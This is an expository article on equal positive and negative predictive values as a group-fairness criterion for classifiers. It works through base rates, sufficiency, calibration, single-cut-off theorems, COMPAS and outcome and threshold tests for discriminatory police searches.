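# Equal positive and negative predictive values across groups as a fairness requirement for classifiers

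## Predictive values, error rates and base rates

A classifier is a rule that uses information about a person to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, a defendant will reoffend, or a patient has a disease. Banks, courts, employers and hospitals act on these predictions. Some are wrong, and the errors may not fall evenly on men and women, or on Black and white defendants. Researchers have therefore tried to define statistically what it means for a classifier to treat groups fairly.

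Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, reduce dozens of proposed fairness criteria to three. The first requires the same share of positive predictions in every group. The second requires the same error rates in every group among people with the same actual outcome. The third, sufficiency, requires that among people who receive the same prediction, the same share have the outcome in every group. For a yes/no classifier, this means equal positive and negative predictive values across groups, so a "high risk" label should be correct equally often in every group, and so should a "low risk" label. The makers of COMPAS, a reoffending score that American judges consult, defended it on this ground in 2016.

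### The four-cell table

The outcome is what the classifier predicts. It may lie in the future, as with repayment of a loan, or it may already have happened without anyone being sure of it, as with financial fraud. A person is positive if they have the outcome, even when the outcome is bad, such as a crime or a tumour. A positive prediction is a prediction that they have it or will have it.

Each person has a prediction and an actual outcome, which makes four possible combinations. Suppose a classifier runs on 600 people, 300 of whom have the outcome.

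| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 240 true positives | 60 false positives | 300 |
| Predicted negative | 60 false negatives | 240 true negatives | 300 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 600 |

The base rate and the selection rate can be calculated from the row and column totals alone, without knowing which predictions were correct. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 300 of 600, or 50%. The selection rate is the share that receives the positive prediction, also 300 of 600.

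The rows give the predictive values. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people predicted positive who turn out positive, here 240 of 300, or 80%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of people predicted negative who turn out negative, also 240 of 300. The false omission rate is the share of people predicted negative who turn out positive, which is one minus NPV, or 20%.

Reading down the columns gives the error rates. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives whom the classifier predicts positive, here 60 of 300, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives whom it predicts negative, also 20%. The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, or 80%. Medical writers call the true positive rate sensitivity and one minus the false positive rate specificity.

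Both kinds of measure use the same cells but divide by different totals, and they are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. "The test is wrong about innocent people 20% of the time" describes a column of the table, while "20% of the people it flags are innocent" describes a row. Both are true in the table above because the example is symmetrical, which hides the difference.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, use lending to illustrate the difference between the true positive rate and PPV. The true positive rate is the fraction of people who would repay a loan that received one, while PPV is the fraction of loan recipients who repay. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani on predictive models in public policy, lists several possible meanings of a fair bail model, two of which differ in the same way. One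 is that people who should be released face the same risk of jail regardless of race, which requires equal false positive rates. Another is that people in jail are equally likely to be there wrongly regardless of race, which requires equal PPV.

The measure a person cares about depends a good deal on what they know. A judge or doctor using a prediction knows the prediction but not the true outcome. *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) argues for predictive values on this ground alone: the purpose of a test is to reach a diagnosis, and sensitivity and specificity do not give the probability that the diagnosis is right. A man who was jailed but would never have reoffended is more likely to ask how often people who would not reoffend are classified as high risk, which is the false positive rate.

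### One test, two base rates

A test with the same error rates gives different predictive values in another group of 600 people, of whom only 180 have the outcome. The true positive rate is still 80%, so the test flags 144 of the 180. The false positive rate is still 20%, so it also flags 84 of the 420 people without the outcome. Of the 228 positive predictions, 144 are right, so PPV falls from 80% to 63%. Of the 372 negative predictions, 336 are right, so NPV rises from 80% to 90%.

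| Base rate | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Selection rate | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 240 | 60 | 60 | 240 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 144 | 84 | 36 | 336 | 38% | 63% | 90% |
| 10% | 48 | 108 | 12 | 432 | 26% | 31% | 97% |

Loong (2003), in *Understanding sensitivity and specificity with the right side of the brain*, drew the 30% and 10% cases as pictures of 100 people for medical readers and got the same percentages. At a base rate of 10%, more than two thirds of the positive predictions are false, even though the test's error rates are the same as at 30%.

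For groups of equal size and a classifier with the same error rates in each, the group in which fewer people have the outcome will have fewer true positives and more false positives, so a positive prediction is less likely to be correct. That group will also have fewer false negatives, so a negative prediction is more likely to be correct.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into algebra. Write b for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

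PPV = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

NPV = ((1 − FPR) × (1 − b)) / ((1 − FPR) × (1 − b) + FNR × b)

The numerator of the PPV formula is the share of the group that is positive and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that is negative and flagged. With a base rate of 30%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, PPV is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. Because the base rate appears in both formulas, changing it while holding the error rates fixed changes PPV, unless the classifier has no false positives or no true positives, and changes NPV, unless it has no false negatives or no true negatives.

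The calculation is simpler with odds, the ratio of people who have the outcome to people who do not. A positive prediction multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, TPR / FPR, which for this test is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 at every base rate. Even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7, or 63%, and odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, or 31%. A positive prediction is therefore equally strong evidence in all three groups, but its predictive value differs because their base rates differ.

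Predictive values also change with the base rate in real tests. Altman and Bland use liver scans from a study in which 75% of the patients had abnormal livers. Of 263 abnormal scans, 231 were correct, a PPV of 88%, and of 81 normal scans, 54 were correct, an NPV of 67%. (They print the NPV as 0.59, but their counts give 0.67.) In a clinic where only 25% of patients had the abnormality, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 45% and an NPV of 95%.

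Loong's most extreme case is a blood test for lupus, a disease that he puts at about 33 people in 100,000. The test detects 94% of cases and gives a negative result for 97% of healthy people, yet in the general population only about 1% of its positive results are correct. A predictive value depends on the group tested as well as the test, and Loong warns that the 1% does not apply to a woman who comes to a doctor with arthritis and a facial rash. Lupus is much more common among people with such symptoms, so her positive result is much more likely to be correct.

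The same difficulty arises for fairness when the two clinics are two demographic groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) states the general result that when base rates differ, a classifier with equal error rates will usually have unequal predictive values, and one with equal predictive values will usually have unequal error rates.

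The example holds error rates fixed while the base rate changes, but in practice error rates tend to change too. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most conditions lie on a continuum, such as blood sugar, and doctors set a cutoff for diagnosis. Tests mostly misclassify people close to the cutoff. Where a disease is common, a larger share of healthy people are just below the cutoff, which raises the false positive rate, and a larger share of sick people are well above it and easier to detect. In their simulations, sensitivity and specificity varied by as much as 30% with prevalence. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) also found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity across a large sample of published diagnostic studies.

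A test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between study populations, and this can change its PPV considerably. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, one study of a test for bacterial infection compares hospital patients with controls from an orthopaedic clinic and reports sensitivity and specificity of 97%. A second study of the same test in the general population reports 72% and 92%. For a doctor whose patients have a 10% base rate, the first study's figures imply a PPV of 78% and the second's imply 50%.

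Predictive values still depend on the base rate. In the simulation that shifts the whole population up or down the continuum, the likelihood ratio rises as the disease gets rarer, so PPV should still fall, but less steeply than the fixed-rate table suggests. Base rates alone therefore aren't enough to work out the gap in PPV between two demographic groups, and someone has to count the four cells of the confusion matrix for each group.

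### Benefits and burdens

In use, a positive prediction usually triggers an action, and who is harmed by each kind of mistake depends on whether that action is welcome.

| Setting | Positive prediction | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Will reoffend, so detained | Person jailed who would not have reoffended | Person released who reoffends, at the cost of a victim |
| Food subsidy | In need, so supported | Money spent on someone who did not need it | Person in need who gets nothing |
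| Loan | Will repay, so granted | Loan that ends in default | Refusal of someone who would have repaid |

Rodolfa and colleagues distinguish punitive from assistive interventions. For punitive ones, where false positives cause the harm, they suggest looking first at measures based on false positives. For assistive ones, the harm falls on people the classifier misses, so false negatives deserve more attention. The same high-risk label can lead to either kind of intervention. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a high-risk classification can mean stricter treatment at bail, parole or sentencing, whereas US federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a high-risk person there receives something closer to a benefit.

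PPV and NPV also depend on which outcome is coded as positive. Baumann and colleagues use repayment, but many lenders would use default, because that is what they are trying to predict. Barocas and colleagues call this inversion a frequent source of confusion, since it turns every false positive into a false negative. It also swaps the predictive values, so the PPV of "will repay" is the NPV of "will default". Requiring both equal PPV and equal NPV therefore means the same thing under either coding, but anyone who requires only equal PPV has to say which outcome counts as positive.

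### Scores, cut-offs and calibration

Most classifiers work in two steps. A model first produces a score that rises with the estimated chance of the outcome. Someone then sets a cut-off, and people at or above it are predicted positive and everyone else negative. The score need not be a probability. For example, a doctor could use body mass index as the score and classify everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes.

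When the score is a probability, the best cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally harmful, the best cut-off is one half, which gives the fewest errors. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan does best by lending only to applicants whose probability of repaying is above 80%. Each cut-off produces its own four-cell table, so PPV, NPV and the error rates depend on the cut-off as well as the score.

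In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define a score as calibrated within groups if, in each group, a fraction z of the people given probability z should have the outcome. For example, if 300 men and 100 women receive a score of 0.3, about 90 of the men and 30 of the women should have the outcome. Kleinberg et al. point out that without calibration, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently, because the score corresponds to a different risk for each.

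Calibration is a property of groups, so a calibrated score of 0.3 need not be the true probability for any particular woman who receives it. Calibration also applies to each score value separately, whereas PPV pools everyone at or above the cut-off.

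## What equal predictive values require, and when this is sufficiency

A classifier has equal predictive values if PPV is the same in every group and NPV is the same in every group. PPV need not equal NPV, and neither has to be high. A classifier whose positive predictions are right 55% of the time in every group meets the PPV half of the requirement.

Write Y for the outcome, R for the prediction and A for the group, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. For every pair of groups a and b, the requirement is:

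P(Y = 1 | R = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1, A = b)

P(Y = 0 | R = 0, A = a) = P(Y = 0 | R = 0, A = b)

The vertical bar means "among", so the left side of the first line is the PPV of group a.

The definition works for any number of groups. *Classification* points out that an auditor interested in both race and sex can treat each combination, such as Black women or white men, as its own group. Four such groups require six equalities, three for PPV and three for NPV. Checking race and sex separately isn't enough, because PPV can be equal for men and women, and equal for Black and white people, but still be lower for Black women than for white women.

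*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives invented parole figures that show why both equalities matter. Positive here means failing on parole.

| | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 60% | 60% |
| Men | 600 | 200 | 400 | 300 | 75% | 43% |
| Men, after tuning | 800 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 80% | 60% |

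Both error rates are 40% in each of the first two rows, so the gaps in predictive values come only from the men's higher base rate. Berk and colleagues then suppose that someone tunes the classifier for men so that it makes as many false positives as false negatives. This makes NPV 60% for both sexes, which they count as removing one kind of unfairness, but it widens the PPV gap from 15 points to 20.

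### The proof for yes/no predictions

Sufficiency is a condition on the outcome, the prediction and the group together: once the prediction is known, the outcome and the group are independent. Formally, for every outcome y, every group a and every prediction r that some member of the group receives:

P(Y = y | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = y | R = r)

The right side pools all the groups. A judge who knows that a defendant was labeled "high risk" could not improve her estimate of how likely he is to reoffend by learning his race.

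For a yes/no outcome and a yes/no prediction, sufficiency is the same as equal predictive values across groups, provided that every group contains some people predicted positive and some predicted negative.

If sufficiency holds, then for r = 1 and y = 1 the left side of the equation is the PPV of group a, and the right side is the PPV of the whole population. This is true of every group, so all the groups have the same PPV. Setting r = 0 and y = 0 gives the same result for NPV.

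Now suppose instead that every group has the same PPV, p. The population's PPV is the average of the group PPVs, weighted by each group's share of the positive predictions, so it is also p. The sufficiency equation therefore holds for r = 1 and y = 1. It also holds for r = 1 and y = 0, because the share of people predicted positive who do not have the outcome is 1 − p in each group and in the population. The same argument from equal NPV covers both cases with r = 0. These are all the combinations of prediction and outcome, so sufficiency holds.

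The proviso matters because a classifier that predicts negative for everyone in a group has an undefined PPV there, zero divided by zero. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) states the equivalence for predictors that are not constant, but the predictor has to vary within each group, since one that varies only between groups can leave a PPV or an NPV undefined.

Berk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts failure on parole for all of 500 men and 50 women, when 80% of each sex fail. PPV is 80% for both sexes and NPV is undefined. They count this as equal treatment. It also satisfies sufficiency, whose equation covers only predictions that someone receives. If 100 more men are added and all of them fail, the men's base rate and PPV both rise to 83%, and the classifier no longer passes.

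### One equality, several levels, several outcomes

Many authors require only equal PPV, which is weaker than sufficiency. Grazioso and colleagues describe a classifier for 100 patients, 10 of them ill, that flags just one person, correctly, so its PPV is 100%. Suppose that in a second group of 100, the same classifier flags all 10 ill patients and nobody else. The two groups then have equal PPV, even though the classifier finds 10% of ill patients in the first and 100% in the second. False negatives do not appear in the PPV formula, but they do affect NPV, which is 91% in the first group and 100% in the second.

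Some tools sort people into more than two levels, such as low, medium and high risk. PPV and NPV don't fully describe these predictions, but the definition of sufficiency still applies. At each level, the same share of people must have the outcome in every group. COMPAS gives defendants scores from 1 to 10, so comparing two groups means checking ten conditions. A tool could meet the conditions for low and high risk but fail for medium, for example if 30% of medium-risk people in one group reoffend and 45% in another.

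The outcome can also have several classes. Suppose a bank predicts whether each borrower is prime, subprime or high risk, and compares what happened to the people it predicted to be prime.

| Predicted prime | Actually prime | Actually subprime | Actually high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, 100 people | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Second group, 100 people | 80 | 0 | 20 |

If a prediction is right 80% of the time in both groups but its mistakes are much more serious in the second, sufficiency fails. Sufficiency requires the whole distribution of outcomes among people with the same prediction to match across groups, including the outcomes of people the classifier got wrong. With a yes/no outcome, this requirement adds nothing to equal predictive values, because the share of people who have the outcome determines the share who don't.

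Grazioso and colleagues propose multi-class predictive parity for this setting. For each class, the share of people predicted to be in it who really are in it must be the same in every group. The bank in the table could meet this requirement, and Grazioso and colleagues acknowledge that it falls short of sufficiency because it doesn't compare the groups' wrong predictions. With three classes, sufficiency imposes six equalities on each pair of groups and multi-class predictive parity imposes three. With two classes, both impose the same two equalities, which are equal positive and negative predictive values. Grazioso and colleagues defend the narrower measure by arguing that decision-makers mostly need correct predictions. That seems reasonable when all mistakes are about equally serious, which isn't true of lending.

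They also tested the common shortcut of splitting a multi-class problem into several yes/no problems, one class against the rest. They trained a classifier to predict whether university students would drop out, remain enrolled or graduate, and compared groups defined by gender and by whether the student was international. On their multi-class measure, the largest gap between groups averaged 63 points over ten test rounds. When they converted the same predictions to yes/no form and compared PPV, the gaps were 38 points for dropping out, 53 for remaining enrolled and 33 for graduating. They conclude that the shortcut usually hides unfairness.

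For predictive values, the two measures differ because they summarise the gaps differently. The PPV of "drops out, against the rest" is the share of predicted dropouts who drop out, which is the same number the multi-class measure uses for that class. The multi-class measure takes the class with the largest gap in each round and then averages over the rounds, so it can never be lower than the average gap for a single class. An auditor who checked all three classes and recorded the largest gap in each round would also have got 63. The yes/no version does omit the actual outcome when a prediction is wrong, for example whether a student wrongly predicted to drop out graduated or was still enrolled. Sufficiency depends on that information, and multi-class predictive parity ignores it too.

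### A perfect classifier, a coin flip and selection by group

A perfect classifier has a PPV and an NPV of 100% in every group, so it meets the requirement whatever the base rates are. In another of Berk and colleagues' examples, 400 of 500 men and 40 of 50 women fail on parole, and the classifier predicts every outcome correctly. If ten more women succeed and the classifier predicts their outcomes correctly too, the women's base rate falls from 80% to 67%, but both predictive values stay at 100%. However, a perfect classifier violates the requirement of equal selection rates whenever base rates differ.

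Perfect here means perfect at predicting the recorded outcome. Grazioso and colleagues warn that if historical or social bias has distorted those outcomes, enforcing sufficiency may perpetuate the bias.

Predicting at random gives unequal predictive values whenever base rates differ. Berk and colleagues imagine a rule that predicts failure on parole for a random 30% of people. The people it picks are a random sample of their group, so PPV equals the group's base rate of failure, and NPV is one minus that rate. For men, 80% of whom fail, PPV is 80% and NPV is 20%. For women, with a base rate of 29%, PPV is 29% and NPV is 71%. These values stay the same if the rule picks a different percentage of people, even if that percentage differs between groups.

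A lottery gives everyone the same chance and has the same error rates in every group, but after the draw, knowing a person's sex still helps a good deal in predicting whether they will fail. When base rates differ, a classifier can have equal predictive values only if it is informative about the outcome in every group. If the outcome were equally common among people predicted positive and people predicted negative in one group, equal predictive values would require that same rate in every group, so the base rates would be equal.

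A classifier can accept everyone in one group and no one in the other. The first group then has no NPV and the second has no PPV, so neither value can be compared across groups. Sufficiency still holds, because everyone with the same prediction belongs to the same group, and learning their group therefore adds no information about the outcome.

In *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) describe an advertiser who wants to show a programming job to likely programmers but has only people's browsing history. In their model, gender affects whether someone is a programmer, visits to one website depend only on gender, and visits to another depend only on being a programmer. They conclude that the only prediction that would satisfy sufficiency is one that perfectly encodes gender. Their analysis assumes that different influences on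 a prediction never cancel out exactly. A rule with selection probabilities tuned separately for men and women can sometimes make them cancel, and so achieve equal predictive values without simply sorting people by gender.

Requiring both predictions to occur in every group excludes the all-or-nothing rule but still allows rules that come very close to it, such as the following one for two groups of 1,000 people.

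| | Accepted | Accepted, with the outcome | Rejected | Rejected, with the outcome | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 990 | 495 | 10 | 3 | 49.8% |
| Second group | 10 | 5 | 990 | 297 | 30.2% |

PPV is 50% and NPV is 70% in both groups, so the rule has equal predictive values, even though it accepts 99% of one group and 1% of the other.

### The names

The requirement has no settled name. "Predictive parity" can mean equal PPV alone or equal PPV and equal NPV. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, use it for equal PPV alone, following Chouldechova, and note that other authors also require equal NPV. Benger and Ligett state in a footnote that they require both. Baer and colleagues also require both, but credit the term to Chouldechova, whose definition covers only PPV. Grazioso and colleagues use both senses. Their binary definition is equal PPV, but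 their multi-class definition requires equal PPV and equal NPV when there are two classes.

Equal PPV and equal NPV together have several other names. Berk and colleagues call the pair conditional use accuracy equality, because it concerns accuracy when someone uses the prediction. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) adopts the same term and adds "negative predictive parity" for equal NPV alone, which Baumann and colleagues call false omission rate parity. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls the pair "predictive value parity". Garg and colleagues attribute another name for the pair, "overall predictive parity", to the legal scholar Mayson.

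Predictive parity can mean equal PPV alone or equal PPV and NPV, and the definition can determine whether it is compatible with equal selection rates. Garg and colleagues show that when base rates differ, a classifier can have equal PPV and equal selection rates, but generally cannot have equal NPV as well.

### Calibration within groups

Sufficiency also applies to scores, where it is very close to calibration within groups. A score calibrated within groups satisfies sufficiency because people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group.

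The converse fails only because sufficiency lets the score values have any names. Suppose a tool rates people low, medium or high, and in every group the outcome occurs in 10% of those rated low, 30% of those rated medium and 60% of those rated high. The ratings satisfy sufficiency, but they are not calibrated because they are not probabilities. Renaming them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 makes them calibrated within groups.

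*Classification* proves that this always works. The proof replaces each score value with the share of people with that value who have the outcome. Under sufficiency this share is the same in every group, so the same replacement rule works for every group. If two old values get the same new value, each had that share in every group, so the merged set does too.

The same relabelling works for a yes/no prediction. If a classifier has a PPV of 80% and an NPV of 70% in every group, replacing "positive" with 0.8 and "negative" with 0.3 gives a two-valued score that is calibrated within groups. But if a score fails sufficiency, applying the same relabelling to every group cannot calibrate it. For example, if a score of 7 means a 40% risk for men and a 55% risk for women, no single new number is right for both.

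American credit scores are a real example of a score that needs relabelling. *Classification* analyses 2003 Federal Reserve data on about 174,000 people, with scores from 0 to 100 that are not probabilities. The share who avoided serious delinquency rises with the score along similar curves for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, so one relabelling would make the score roughly calibrated within all four groups.

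The terms vary here too. Garg and colleagues call a score "calibrated" if each value corresponds to the same risk in every group, which is sufficiency, and "well-calibrated" if that risk also equals the score. Chouldechova calls sufficiency "test-fairness".

Scores often come close to sufficiency without anyone aiming for it. The best possible score, the true probability of the outcome given everything known about a person, is calibrated within any group that the known information identifies, and learning algorithms are designed to approximate that score. *Classification* reports that a standard model, trained without a fairness constraint to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Calibration within groups generally fails if the model cannot detect group membership from its data. Even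 when a score is calibrated within each group, yes/no predictions made by applying a cut-off to it will usually not have equal predictive values.

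## Why a calibrated score with one cut-off gives unequal predictive values

Suppose a lender scores two groups of 100 applicants on their chance of repaying a loan, and the score takes only four values. The score is calibrated within groups, so 90% of the people who score 0.9 in either group would repay, and the other three values match the repayment rates in the same way.

| Score | Group A: people | Group A: would repay | Group B: people | Group B: would repay |
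|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 100 | 34 |

The lender accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or more. In group A that is 60 people, of whom 48 repay, so PPV is 80%. Of the 40 it refuses, 32 would have defaulted, so NPV is also 80%. In group B it accepts 30 people, of whom 21 repay, so PPV is 70%. Of the 70 it refuses, 57 would have defaulted, so NPV is 81.4%. The predictive values differ even though each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups and the lender uses the same cut-off for everyone.

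With one cut-off, predictive values can differ between groups because PPV is the average score of the people above the cut-off, and NPV is one minus the average score of the people below it. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) prove this in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* for any score that is calibrated within groups. A decision that depends only on the score and the group adds no further information about the outcome, so 60% of accepted people with a score of 0.6 still repay. Pooling accepted people across all scores therefore gives a repayment rate equal to their average score.

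In group A, two thirds of the accepted applicants score 0.9 and one third score 0.6, for an average of 0.8. In group B the proportions are reversed, so the average is 0.7. Below the cut-off, group A has as many people at 0.3 as at 0.1, while group B has more at 0.1, so group B's average is slightly lower. An applicant's group adds no information about the outcome if we know the exact score, but it does if we know only that the applicant was accepted, because accepted members of group A are twice as likely as those of group B to have scored 0.9.

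Benger and Ligett point out that sufficiency, unlike some other fairness criteria, can be lost when a cut-off is applied to a score. A score with the same distribution in every group gives equal selection rates at every cut-off, and a score with the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome gives equal error rates. Sufficiency requires each score value to correspond to the same outcome probability in every group, but a cut-off merges many values into two. Even a score equal to each person's true probability generally loses sufficiency this way.

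Even two groups with the same base rate can have different predictive values if their scores are spread differently. If a group C has 30 people at 0.9 and 70 at 0.1, its base rate is 34%, the same as group B's, and the lender again accepts 30 people, but PPV and NPV are both 90%. Group C's PPV is also higher than group A's, although far fewer of its members would repay. The philosopher Brian Hedden's argument against the requirement, which replaces people with coins of known bias, relies on the same effect of spread.

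### When equality survives

The size of the gap depends on where the lender puts the cut-off.

| Cut-off | PPV in A | PPV in B | NPV in A | NPV in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

A cut-off of 0.9 gives equal PPV across groups because everyone accepted has the same score, and a cut-off of 0.3 gives equal NPV because everyone refused has the same score. Neither cut-off makes both equal. If the score has only two values, the same two in each group, a cut-off that separates them makes both PPV and NPV equal, because everyone on the same side of the cut-off has the same score.

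With more score values, both equalities hold if the groups have the same mix of scores on each side of the cut-off. Suppose a fourth group has 200 people, with 40, 20, 70 and 70 in the four bands. The lender accepts 30% of them, compared with 60% of group A, and their base rate is 38%. But as in group A, two thirds of those accepted score 0.9, and those refused are split evenly between 0.3 and 0.1, so PPV and NPV are 80% in both groups. Different mixes can also have the same average by chance, but the lender can't rely on that.

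Chouldechova examined COMPAS scores for 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. PPV was about the same for both races when "high risk" meant a score above 4 or any higher number, but not when the cut-off was lower. At the lowest cut-off, everyone is high risk, so PPV is the share who reoffend, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A higher cut-off leaves fewer score values in the high-risk range, so differences in how the two groups are spread across those values can affect PPV less.

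### The single cut-off theorem

Canetti and colleagues prove that no method of choosing a single cut-off guarantees equal PPV, or equal NPV, across groups for every score that is calibrated within groups. This holds even if a lottery decides for people exactly at the cut-off, such as accepting 40% of those who score 0.6, provided the odds are the same for every group.

The simplest counterexample is a score that gives each person their group's base rate, 0.56 for everyone in group A and 0.34 for everyone in group B. The score is calibrated within groups, but anyone the lender accepts has a 56% chance of repaying if they are from A and a 34% chance if they are from B, so PPV cannot be equal even if the lender uses a different rule for each group. Canetti and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, since a score that is the same for every member of a group is of little use.

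They therefore also consider scores that take the same set of values in every group. Accepting only people with the highest score then always equalises PPV, but for some scores no other cut-off does. Their proof uses ten score values. One group has equal numbers of people at each value, and in the other the number is proportional to the value. With any cut-off below the top value, the accepted people in the second group include relatively more with high scores, so their average score, and therefore the PPV, is higher. If the values run from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, accepting scores of 0.2 or more gives PPVs of 60% and 71%, and accepting scores of 0.6 or more gives 80% and 82.5%.

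The same results hold for NPV, with the lowest score in place of the highest. Accepting only the top scorers is too strict for most purposes. A lender could instead use a different cut-off for each group, which can equalise PPV or NPV but not always both. The theorem doesn't determine how large the gap will be, and a gap of 2.5 points might not worry anyone.

### A mistake and its correction

A well-calibrated score can have different PPVs in two groups at a given cut-off, because the groups' score distributions can differ. Chouldechova made this point in the February 2017 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. In the 2016 version, Chouldechova had called it "easily verified" that if each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, the high-risk label made from it has the same PPV in both.

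The correction changed one premise of the paper's main result. The 2016 version attributed COMPAS's unequal error rates to calibration combined with different rates of reoffending, and the 2017 version replaced calibration with equal PPV. But a calibrated score with one cut-off can have equal error rates even when base rates differ. For example, the earlier test had the same error rates at base rates of 50% and 30%. Replacing each person's result with the probability of the outcome, given that result and their group, produces a score that is calibrated within groups. A single cut-off of 0.5 then gives the same classifications as the original test, so the error rates are still equal.

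### The outcome test

Economists and criminologists also use unequal success rates as evidence of discrimination by decision-makers. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, trace this method, called the outcome test, to the economist Gary Becker. If a bank's loans to minority applicants are repaid more often than its loans to white applicants, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally qualified minority applicants. In policing, the success rate is the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband such as drugs or weapons. If searches of Black drivers have a lower hit rate than searches of white drivers, police may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

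A decision's success rate is its PPV, so the outcome test treats unequal PPV as a sign of a double standard. The test is appealing because it needs no information about people who were turned down or never searched. The older benchmark test compares decision rates, such as the share of each group that gets a loan. A gap in these rates might only mean that one group's applicants were better qualified, and researchers rarely have enough data to rule that out. Becker argued that even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average, those who get loans should repay as often as white borrowers if the bank applies the same standard to both.

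The four-band example shows how the outcome test, which compares average success rates among everyone who qualified, can mislead. The lender uses a cut-off of 0.6 for both groups, but its group A borrowers repay 80% of the time and its group B borrowers 70% of the time. An auditor using the test would wrongly conclude that the lender held group A to a higher standard. A double standard would show up in the success rate among people who only just qualified, which is 60% in both groups. The test's averages also include people well above the cut-off, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

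In a policing example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone with a chance of at least 10%, regardless of race. Searches of white drivers therefore find contraband 75% of the time, and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time.

The outcome test can also miss discrimination, as *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) notes. If the lender accepted everyone at 0.9 in both groups, but at 0.6 accepted all 20 people in group A and only 5 of the 20 in group B, PPV would be 80% in both groups.

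Knowles, Persico and Todd defended the outcome test in 2001 with an economic model. In it, drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and officers weigh the value of a find against the cost of searching. In equilibrium the hit rate equals the search threshold, so there is no infra-marginality problem. Simoiu and colleagues report the main objection, made by Engel and Tillyer, that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is, which seems a demanding assumption.

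### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the search thresholds. They define discrimination as a lower threshold for one race than for another, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Their definition leaves out statistical discrimination, in which an officer uses race to improve an estimate of risk.

Simoiu and colleagues first show why search rates and hit rates aren't enough to detect discrimination. Suppose officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Officers might be searching red drivers at a 30% chance of contraband and blue drivers at 35%, in which case red drivers face discrimination. But the same figures could arise if the thresholds were 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, in which case blue drivers face it. In the second case, blue drivers' risks are more spread out, which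 makes the guilty ones easier to spot. Simoiu and colleagues consider this case quite ordinary. For example, innocent people who expect discrimination may act nervously, which makes them harder to tell apart from guilty people.

Their threshold test fits a statistical model to the search and hit rates. Each stopped driver has some probability of carrying contraband, and the distribution of these probabilities depends on race and police department. Officers search a driver if this probability reaches their department's threshold for the driver's race, and the search finds contraband with the same probability. Each combination of race and department has three unknowns, two for the shape of the distribution and one for the threshold, but only two observed rates. With 100 departments and four races, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. The model reduces the unknowns to 606 by assuming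 that each distribution combines a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race.

Simoiu and colleagues applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops that North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments made between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated search threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
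| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
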